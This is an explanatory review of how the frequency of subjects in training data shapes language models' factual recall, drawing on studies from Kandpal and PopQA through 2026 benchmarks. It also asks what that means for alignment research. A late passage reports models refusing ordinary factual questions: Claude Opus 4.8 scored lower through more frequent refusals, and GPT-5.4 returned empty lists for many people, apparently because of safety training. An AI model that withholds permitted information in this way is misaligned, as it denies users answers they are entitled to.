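# Training data frequency and language model competence, from rare facts to alignment research

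## What makes a subject common or rare in training data?

The frequency effect is the difference between a language model's performance on material that appears often in its training text and its performance on comparable material that appears rarely. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from its pretraining data, the very large body of text, mostly web pages, on which its developers first train it. A model's exposure to a fact, term or kind of problem is the number of times it appears in the training text. Exposure is very uneven, with a small number of subjects taking up much of the text and very many others, called the long tail, appearing only a few times each.

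The effect matters for small fields such as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Its literature is small beside that of capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general. If models do poorly on subjects with little literature, AI should speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and the means of controlling AI systems could fall behind the systems themselves. Whether the frequency effect supports that prediction is an open question. The answer depends partly on what is rare, since a subject that is rare on the web can be common in training data, and work on a rare subject can require very common skills.

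### From the web to the model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. Each occurrence of a fact contributes a small adjustment, so the expected adjustment towards a fact is proportional to its share of the corpus, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia point out in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

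Several shorter stages follow pretraining. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute released the data for every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training on 100 billion tokens of selected material and then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The team then fine-tuned the models on example answers, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. Some of the models learned to produce thinking, intermediate text that comes before the final answer.

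"Mid-training" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and the final stages that uses data more specialized than general web text, often rich in code, mathematics and instructions. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a remedy for the diminishing returns of noisy text.

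These stages can raise a subject far above its share of the web. Mathematical web pages held about 0.4 percent of the tokens in the Olmo 3 team's pool of cleaned text. The team repeated them until they filled 2.56 percent of the pretraining mix, and synthetic mathematics, written or rewritten by other models, filled about 19 percent of mid-training. Code rose from 1.5 percent of the pool to 6.9 percent of pretraining and 20 percent of mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the mid-training mixes of the earlier Olmo 2, which were similar, with between 11 and 21 percent mathematics. Because mid-training is short, it still includes fewer tokens of mathematics than pretraining does (about 19 billion against 152 billion for Olmo 3). But this mathematics comes late in training, and some of it imitates the practice problems of a standard mathematics benchmark.

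The Olmo 3 team chose its pretraining mix by experiment, using the method in *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026). It trained many small, 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the answers to a set of test tasks, and computed the mixture with the best expected score. That mixture strongly favored science, technology and software over other web topics. A subject therefore gains weight when developers have a test for it. Small subjects are at a further disadvantage, because the team saved any valuable source for mid-training if it was too small to make a difference among trillions of tokens.

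Most web documents are removed before training. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion. Rules against spam, non-English text and other unwanted pages left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each remaining page for quality. In one example they give, the pipeline drops the lowest-scoring 40 percent of the data and includes the top 5 percent seven times. Under that rule, a fact would appear in the training data 700 times if it were on a hundred pages in the top 5 percent, but not at all if it were only on pages in the bottom 40 percent.

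### Facts, terms, procedures and fields

Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, and they call low frequency a "necessary but insufficient" condition for it. Definitions differ partly because researchers count different kinds of things.

A fact can be rare even when the terms it links (words, names or numbers) are all common. The statement that Dante was born in Florence links two common names, but most text that mentions Florence has nothing to do with anyone's birth. How common a term is also depends on which text is counted. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared how often clinical abbreviations appear in hospital notes and in Dolma, a public pretraining corpus, and found a rank correlation of only 0.15, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. Hospital staff may write a term every day in records that never reach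 the web.

A procedure is a way of doing something, such as multiplying two numbers or fitting a statistical model. It has no fixed wording, so a corpus can contain many multiplications without the word "multiply". People also never write down much of their practical know-how. A field is a whole literature, with its own facts, terms and common procedures. Researchers can measure a field's share of the tokens with a classifier that assigns each document to a topic. The Olmo 3 team used 24 topics, including "Politics" and "Science and Technology", which are too broad to isolate a specialty like alignment research.

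A single paper can be rare in one of these respects and common in another. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn to tell which of two countries is larger, and how often each country must be mentioned affects the strategies they pick up along the way. Few papers deal with that subject, but the main tool is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. The researchers checked the fit with five-fold cross-validation, fitting the regression on four fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. Introductory courses in statistics and machine learning teach both methods. An AI model that helped with such a paper would need a little rare knowledge and a good deal of very common skill,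 and a count of papers on the subject would measure only the rare part.

### How researchers count

The usual way to measure how common a fact is in training data is to count the documents that mention both of the entities it connects. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They first ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over the whole corpus. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A document can mention both without saying that Dante was born there. When they read a sample of 300 documents counted this way, 33 percent contained enough to answer the question, another 27 percent contained something relevant, and the remaining 40 percent or so were irrelevant.

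Simpler tools, which search for the name as a string of letters, do worse. "Buffalo" may mean a city, an animal or a football team, and an article about the Buffalo Bills will often just say "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labeled the entities in all of English Wikipedia, including such indirect mentions, and trained models on the result. Its search stayed more than 97 percent precise as it retrieved more passages, while the precision of a search for names and aliases that ignored capital letters fell to 27 percent. With the new labels, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked a model's accuracy more closely than the popularity of either one did.

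Counting how often two names appear in the same document can also overstate how often a model sees them together, because training often cuts long documents into sequences of fixed length and the names may fall in different sequences. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared counts over whole documents with counts within the actual training sequences. The document counts were slightly too high, but close enough that this error seems minor compared with the errors caused by names.

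Terms are easier to count. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted every whole number of fewer than seven digits in the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes, and counted combinations of terms when they fell within a window of five words. They then defined a performance gap over arithmetic questions:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10 percent − accuracy on the least frequent 10 percent

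This measures the frequency effect, but the five-word window misses any connection that takes more words to express, and it doesn't distinguish a multiplication from a date or a football score. Even the rare numbers in the study appeared millions of times, so they were rare only relative to the other numbers.

### When the corpus is secret

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so researchers estimate how often a subject appears in it using a frequency proxy, such as page views, citation counts or the number of public code repositories that use a tool.

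When a model's training data is secret, researchers can count how often a subject appears in a public corpus and assume the secret one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for OpenAI's GPT-3 by scaling up those from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The assumption looks reasonable for trivia questions, because counts from five public corpora ranked the questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. But trivia questions mostly concern well-documented things, so the agreement may not extend to specialist subjects.

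Wikipedia page views are even easier to obtain, and they estimate frequency fairly well for common subjects. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their frequency in the Pile. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models give to each name, which it used as a sign of how familiar the name is.

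Page views are a poor proxy for exposure in the long tail. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 names appear in the full 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data. The rank correlation between page views and exposure was 0.76 over all the names but 0.10 among the rare ones. The sample exaggerates this contrast somewhat because it holds only the 200 most common and 200 least common names of each type. Almost any proxy could tell those two groups apart, and correlations shrink within a narrow range. But the Olmo models' own judgments of popularity followed exposure better among the same rare names, with a correlation of about 0.3 when the models compared names in pairs, so page views do seem to lose real information there. This is a problem because the long tail is where most studies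 of the frequency effect need a proxy.

Counts of links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about entities, are a weaker proxy for frequency in training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.29 between counts in the graph Wikidata and counts in the training corpus Dolma. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared graph links, page views and frequency in Wikipedia text and found that no pair correlated above 0.41, so these proxies are not interchangeable. If developers release a model's parameters but not its training data, researchers can estimate a term's frequency from the model's internal representations. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to do this, and its error stayed low on a second model trained on a different corpus.

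Even a perfect count of the public web would differ from what a model saw in training, because developers filter and repeat data. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test of rare facts from pages that a quality filter rejects, and they describe their counts as only an "observational proxy" for what any given model received. Training recipes also differ between developers. Pan and colleagues note that many recipes sample Wikipedia repeatedly, whereas the Olmo 3 mix contains fewer Wikipedia tokens than the pool it came from.

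### Why the plots are logarithmic

Counts of this kind cover an enormous range. Chan and colleagues found 441 million mentions of China in Olmo 2's pretraining data and 6.8 million of Luxembourg, which is still far more common than most names. On an ordinary axis, nearly all names would sit near the left edge, so researchers use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the count by the same factor, usually ten. For example, Kandpal and colleagues group questions with 1 to 10 relevant documents, then those with 10 to 100, and so on.

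A straight line on such a plot means that accuracy is roughly a + b·log₁₀(n), where n is the count, so each tenfold increase adds the same b points. Going from 10 documents to 100 takes 90 more, while the same gain starting from 10,000 takes 90,000 more. If something like this held for whole fields, the difference in accuracy between two fields would depend on the ratio of the sizes of their literatures rather than the absolute difference.

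### Rare, or only harder?

The usual test is a closed-book question, which the model must answer from its parameters, without documents or search. A wrong answer may mean that the fact was never encoded in the parameters, or that it was encoded but the model cannot recall it when the question is worded differently. Low exposure may also have nothing to do with the failure. Questions about rare things may be harder for other reasons, which statisticians call confounding, and then accuracy would be lower for rarer things even if exposure had no effect. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* gives an example from multiple-choice tests, where the correct answer is often less popular than the wrong ones, so popularity, difficulty and plausibility all vary together.

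Frequency can also make a model look better than it is. Large countries appear in text more often than small ones (the correlation between mentions and area is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that always picked the more familiar country would often be right about which is larger without any knowledge of areas. It would fail on France and Brazil, because France has about three times as many mentions even though Brazil is about fifteen times as large.

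Kandpal and colleagues checked whether people find the same questions hard, and they also ran a stronger test by changing the training text and training again. Chan and colleagues trained models of 163 million parameters on text that mentioned every country about equally often, and the early tendency to pick the more frequent country became much weaker. Because the researchers changed the frequencies themselves, this is good evidence that frequency was a cause, though only in very small models. Frequency still leaves a lot unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues found that their largest model learned some facts from fewer than ten passages and forgot others that had appeared in more than a thousand.

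Confounding is much harder to remove from comparisons between whole fields. Alignment research has a smaller literature than capabilities research, but it is also younger, and its criteria for success are often less clear. Developers can often judge a capabilities project by a benchmark score, which also helps them select training data and reward a model during RL. A model that works as an agent with search tools can also read papers that its training data lacked. If AI turned out to be less useful for alignment research, the size of the literature would be only one of several possible reasons.

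## Do models answer questions about rare facts less accurately?

Language models answer questions about rare facts less accurately, but the facts they get wrong are much rarer now than in 2022. That year, Kandpal and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. They could count these documents directly for two of the model families they tested, because those families' training corpora were public.

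### From Dante and Florence to a count

The researchers ran the entity linker DBpedia Spotlight over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For every entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. They then ran the linker over the questions and answers in TriviaQA, a test made up of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a test made up of questions people typed into Google.

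For the question about Dante's birthplace, the accepted answers are "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". The researchers used the most common entity among these, which is Florence. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. This question names only Dante, so its count of relevant documents is the number that appear on both Dante's list and Florence's.

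In the manual check described earlier, only a third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of 30 may mean that about ten documents state the fact. If that share is the same for rare and common facts, the error moves the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the share differed, which is plausible because two famous names can appear together for many reasons.

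Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question with a count of zero, assuming that the entity linker had failed, so their results do not cover facts that are missing from the corpus. They also counted documents that mention only the question entity or only the answer entity. Accuracy rose with both counts overall. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was correlated with accuracy, so what helps a model seems to be text that connects the two.

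### About ten points for every tenfold increase

The two model families with public training data were GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. Each prompt contained four example questions with answers, followed by the test question. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25 percent on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55 percent on questions with about 10,000. This gives a slope of roughly

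b = (55 − 25) / (log₁₀ 10,000 − log₁₀ 10) = 30 / 3 = 10 percentage points per tenfold increase.

At that rate, doubling the number of documents about a fact adds about 3 points, and making the corpus five times larger with the same mix of subjects adds about 7. Kandpal and colleagues likewise concluded that collecting more text of the same kind would improve accuracy on rare facts only a little. Switching to different text would not help much either, because the corpora they compared covered the same facts in similar proportions.

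The slope is a rough average for one model on one test. It cannot hold at every count, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. It also depends on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, so small models missed many common facts too. The slope also applies only to facts. Models are more accurate at arithmetic with common numbers too, but arithmetic involves calculation as well as memory.

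### Evidence that exposure is the cause

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers measured human accuracy on items from Natural Questions. Five people had answered each item with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the researchers scored each person against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. The researchers suggest that questions about rare things more often ask for simple facts, and that Wikipedia's articles on rare things are shorter, which makes the answers easier to find.

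The comparison suggests that the rare questions were no more confusing or ambiguous than the common ones. It does not show how well anyone remembers rare facts, because these people were reading. In a second test, the researchers gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word passage containing the answer. The models also did better on rare questions than on common ones, so they could handle the questions but had lacked the information.

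In their retraining experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of filtered web pages. They grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents, with each group spanning a tenfold range, and picked 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to any of the chosen questions, about 30 percent of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on chosen questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on those that had few, because the first model had rarely answered them correctly.

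The large loss on common facts is good evidence that the first model learned those facts from the deleted documents. However, the second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The researchers reported results only for questions whose documents they had deleted, so some of the loss may come from the shorter training. The experiment also compared training on all of the relevant documents with training on none. It did not test whether a model learns a fact better from 1,000 documents than from 100, so the evidence for the ten-point slope remains a correlation.

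### The quadrillion-parameter forecast

If developers can't easily find more text about a rare fact, a larger model might still learn more from the same few documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the model's size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

They then extended the line to estimate how large a model would need to be to match the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained specifically for the test. Their introduction gives the size as about one quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters, but the section with the calculation gives more than one quintillion (10¹⁸). They do not explain the difference, though they note that the answer varies with the test and the model family.

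Even the lower figure depended on the line staying straight until models were more than 5,000 times larger than the largest BLOOM, and on developers continuing to train models in much the same way on much the same data. Later models have done better than the forecast with far fewer parameters.

### PopQA and the least popular subjects

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic about the benefits of model size. They suspected that the usual tests contained too many well-known subjects, so they built a new one called PopQA. They drew facts at random from the database Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of relation such as a person's birthplace or a film's director, and used fixed templates to turn them into about 14,000 questions. They used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article as a proxy for frequency.

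GPT-3 answered 35 percent of the questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model answered 25 percent. Accuracy rose with page views for nearly every kind of relation. The correlation was about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 but only about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, because the smaller model had learned few of even the popular facts.

Model size made little difference to accuracy on the 4,000 least popular questions. A model with 6 billion parameters answered 15 percent of them correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16 percent, and GPT-3 answered 19 percent. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. A place's name often suggests its country, and models tended to give the most common answer when there were few possible ones, such as "red" for a color.

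Giving models text to consult helped much more than making them larger. Mallen and colleagues searched Wikipedia for each question and put the best-matching paragraph in front of it. With this help, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on the 4,000 least popular questions than GPT-3 did without it. GPT-3's overall accuracy rose by 7 percentage points with the added paragraph, which corrected its answers to 17 percent of the questions but made correct answers wrong on another 10 percent. The paragraph contained the right answer for only 14 percent of the questions GPT-3 newly got wrong, compared with 42 percent of all questions.

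The researchers therefore tried searching only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of relation. Their best system combined this with background passages that GPT-3 wrote for itself. It answered 46.5 percent of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike.

The search step can also work less well for rare subjects. Many search systems are trained language models that convert questions and passages into lists of numbers and look for close matches. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the ten best matches for a PopQA question included the answer. Contriever, one such system, scored 80 percent for common subjects and 52 percent for rare ones. BM25, an older method that matches words, did better on rare subjects (63 percent) than on common ones (54 percent). Zhang and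 colleagues then trained Contriever further on 22,000 artificial questions about unpopular subjects, which raised its score for rare subjects to 74.5 percent and closed most of the gap with its original score for common ones.

### Model size and rare facts since 2022

Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were much better at rare facts, while Mallen and colleagues found almost no improvement. More recent results suggest that both were right about the models and questions they studied. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked 201 models up to 1,400 questions that reasoning alone cannot answer, such as the founding year of a particular museum. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to tier 4 if a model with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 32 billion did not.

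Lower accuracy in the harder tiers is therefore partly a result of the test's design. But Li also used page views and citation counts to find candidates for those tiers, so the tiers run roughly from common facts to rare ones.

Among 93 open models of known size, average accuracy rose by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Within a single tier, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as models grew, staying low at first, then climbing steeply and finally leveling off. A tenfold increase in size added about 30 points in tier 4, but only 8 in tier 6 and 2 in tier 7. For the least popular facts, the models that Mallen and colleagues tested were probably still on the flat early part of the curve. This may be one reason the quadrillion-parameter forecast was so high, since a straight line drawn through that part misses the steep climb that follows.

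The leading models of 2026 are well past that point for most of Li's questions. GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6 percent over the seven tiers and Claude Fable 5 averaged 80.5 percent. GPT-5.5 answered 67.4 percent of the tier 6 questions correctly, but the leading models reached only about 22 to 28 percent in tier 7, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5.5, but Li estimates from its score that an open model would need between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters to do as well. A quadrillion is more than 60 times the top of that range.

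Model size seems to matter as much as it ever did. Li compared open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that, at a given size, newer ones scored only 0.13 points higher per month of release date, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, but developers apparently haven't found ways to fit many more facts into them.

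### Closed-book scores in late 2026

By November 2024, TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy to separate the best models, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). That paper introduced SimpleQA, a harder closed-book test on which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50 percent. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions.

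*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has more recent scores. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models answer without tools and are told that it is better to admit ignorance than to answer wrongly. At launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy, 39 percent. GPT-5.5 later led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 57 percent, and the company then recorded 67 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

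In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed AA-Omniscience questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent of questions answered correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong.

These scores show that closed-book knowledge has improved quickly, but they provide little evidence about the frequency effect. The company tested its questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough, so a difference in accuracy between two fields could come from the choice of questions. The published comparison of fields also rescales the scores within each field, so readers can't tell from it whether models do worse on subjects with less text. It does show that models have different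 strengths, since at launch Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

Other tests leave out many rare facts by design. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) measures closed-book recall, but it uses only questions that reflect the interests of many users and have answers in Wikipedia.

### The frequency effect in current models

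In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) report results by popularity. They told models to list everything they knew about a subject rather than answer set questions. They measured recall, here the share of facts from Wikipedia and other web pages that the model's list covered. They grouped subjects by the number of statements about each in Wikidata, their measure of popularity, with 200 subjects in each group.

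| Model | Recall, under 20 statements | Recall, 20 to 49 statements | Recall, 50 or more statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 covered noticeably more about the most popular subjects. Llama 4 Scout covered so little about any subject that a difference would be hard to see. GPT-5.4's statements were about as reliable for obscure subjects as for popular ones. The sources supported 76 percent of its statements about the least popular group and 79 percent of those about the most popular.

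The prompt may have caused some of this, because it included guidance that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. A model that followed this guidance would list fewer facts about an obscure subject even if it could list more. Wikidata counts are also a weak proxy for exposure.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked at whole topics. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the database OpenAlex, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference was real and accurate, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The quality score combines the two and runs from 0 to 1. In 37 of the 38 models, quality was positively correlated with the number of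 works on the topic. For 16 open models of known size, the researchers fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Where the curve is steepest, ten times as many works add about 0.115 to the quality score. That is close to BLOOM's ten points, although the two studies measured different things. Model size has a larger effect: its coefficient, 1.48, is about 3.2 times the 0.46 for the number of works, so a model ten times larger would do as well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer works. The formula accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in quality. Because the study is correlational, some of the apparent effect of the number of works may have other causes.

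DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the smaller topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. This forecast is much less daunting than the one from 2022, but comparing these two topics exaggerates the effect of frequency on this model's scores. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between its scores and the number of works on each topic was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues explain that the model did well on nearly every topic, which left little room for a trend. Rural school dropout is also an extreme case, because a model asked for ten references has only 32 works to choose from.

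A model may score low on rare facts that it has learned. It may have declined to answer, which most of these tests count as a failure. Li found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 percent, below the older Opus 4.6's 73.5 percent, and attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. Giordano and Razniewski found that GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category, and they suspect that safety training was the reason. A model may also recall only part of what it has learned, which is why Pan and colleagues test whether it can give every verified account of a rare fact. Leading models may have stored most rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that they encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble recalling them.

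## Are rare facts never learned, or learned but hard to recall?

Both happen, and the balance depends on the size of the model. Small models never store most rare facts. The leading models have stored nearly all the rare facts that researchers have checked, at least those in Wikipedia, but often cannot produce them when asked directly. Thinking before answering can often help a model recall a fact it has stored, but a fact it never stored has to come from more training or a search.

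### Small gains, then forgetting

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn individual facts. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an early relative of Olmo 3, on the usual data. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of the batch (the texts a model processes in one step) with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars led by Zorgon. The models could not have learned these facts from earlier text. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, some ten times reworded, and some only once. The researchers then tracked the probability the models gave to the correct ending of each of 1,800 test sentences.

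The probability rose soon after each exposure and then fell as training continued on other text. Each new exposure added another small gain, so the probability of a fact that came back often enough kept building up. The share of the gain that remained fell in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the time since the last exposure:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

Here R is the share retained, t is the number of training steps since the gain peaked, and a is the rate of forgetting. Forgetting is fast at first and slower later, but retention eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still accumulate knowledge of a fact. If a model loses a gain completely after a billion tokens, it will never learn a fact that appears once every two billion, however long it trains, because each exposure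 starts from nothing.

This explanation of the long tail is a hypothesis that the researchers extrapolated from short runs with invented facts, and they note that related facts elsewhere in the data could change the threshold. But two of their other results also suggest that longer training is a poor remedy. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, while a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion. Varying the wording of a passage usually slowed forgetting. Repeating it word for word gave larger immediate gains, but the two methods had similar results by the end of the experiment.

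Real facts are harder to follow like this, because a search for exact text misses other wordings. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, tried to avoid counting. They took eight models, each trained on web pages from a different year, and measured how much the probability of a question and its correct answer varied between them. Six other models did about equally well on the most and least variable questions early in training, but later improved faster on the variable ones. These models seem to have slowly accumulated knowledge that was less steadily represented, but this is weak evidence about rare facts, because variation from year to year is not the same as low frequency. The models also ended up doing better on the variable questions, by 7.3 points on average, though the gap shrank to 1.4 points with fuller controls for difficulty.

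### How much a model can store

A model can also store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit by training models of 1 million to 500 million parameters only on invented biographies. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer, all chosen at random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information it contained. For example, a birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which is about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200). A model that gives the right date a probability of 1 has stored all 16 bits, and a model that splits the probability equally between the right date and one other has stored 15.

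The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. A biography contains about 48 bits, plus a few for the person's name. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the biographies of nearly 4 million people at 1,000 exposures each, but only about half as many at 100. The 2-bit limit hardly changed with the network's shape. Li cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

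Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters, storing 2 bits per parameter, has room for all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Models of that size still miss much of what is in Wikipedia, partly because real training data contains much else. When seven eighths of the training text was "junk", the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each of those facts still appeared 100 times. With 1,000 exposures per fact, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3, so junk did the most harm to the rarer facts. The models could partly learn to tell good sources from bad ones. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web address might identify Wikipedia, capacity at 100 exposures fell by a factor of only 2.

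### Thresholds in the training mixture

In some mixtures, a model learns almost nothing from the rarer source. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on synthetic biographies mixed with web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30 percent or less of the text. When they made up 40 percent, it recalled about 80 percent of the facts in them.

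Longer training did not solve the problem. A model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times in a mixture that was 20 percent biographies, and its accuracy stayed near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 exposures had been enough for a model to store as many facts as it could when the training text contained only biographies. So whether a model learns a fact depends on the fact's share of the training text as well as the number of exposures.

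Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity reduces its overall prediction error most by storing whatever helps most per bit. Storing a fact helps in proportion to how often the fact comes up, while the benefit of storing more about general web text shrinks as the model grows. A larger model therefore reaches the point where rarer facts are worth the space. If the loss on web text falls as M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

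f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The researchers tested this on 10,000 biographies whose frequencies varied widely. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 and measured 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They also estimated thresholds for PopQA in three families of open models, using page views as a proxy for frequency. The threshold generally fell as the models grew, though the rate varied by family. This may explain why Li found that models made little progress on each tier of rare facts until they reached a certain size.

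A model can therefore learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. Deleting three quarters of the biographies and repeating the rest more often raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 23.5 percent. Keeping 56 percent of the biographies raised it to about 40 percent, but keeping 62.5 percent made each one too rare again, and accuracy dropped back to near zero.

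Real corpora probably do not show such sharp jumps. Gu and colleagues expect different kinds of facts to have different thresholds, and averaging over many thresholds would produce a gradual slope like the one Kandpal and colleagues found.

### Teaching rare facts to a finished model

Developers can also keep training a finished model on new documents. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) further trained three models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on updated Wikipedia pages for 100 people and places. Some subjects appeared often in a public pretraining corpus and others rarely. After each pass through the pages, the researchers asked ten questions about each subject and scored how much of the correct answer the model's response contained. They counted a subject as learned if the average score was at least 60 percent.

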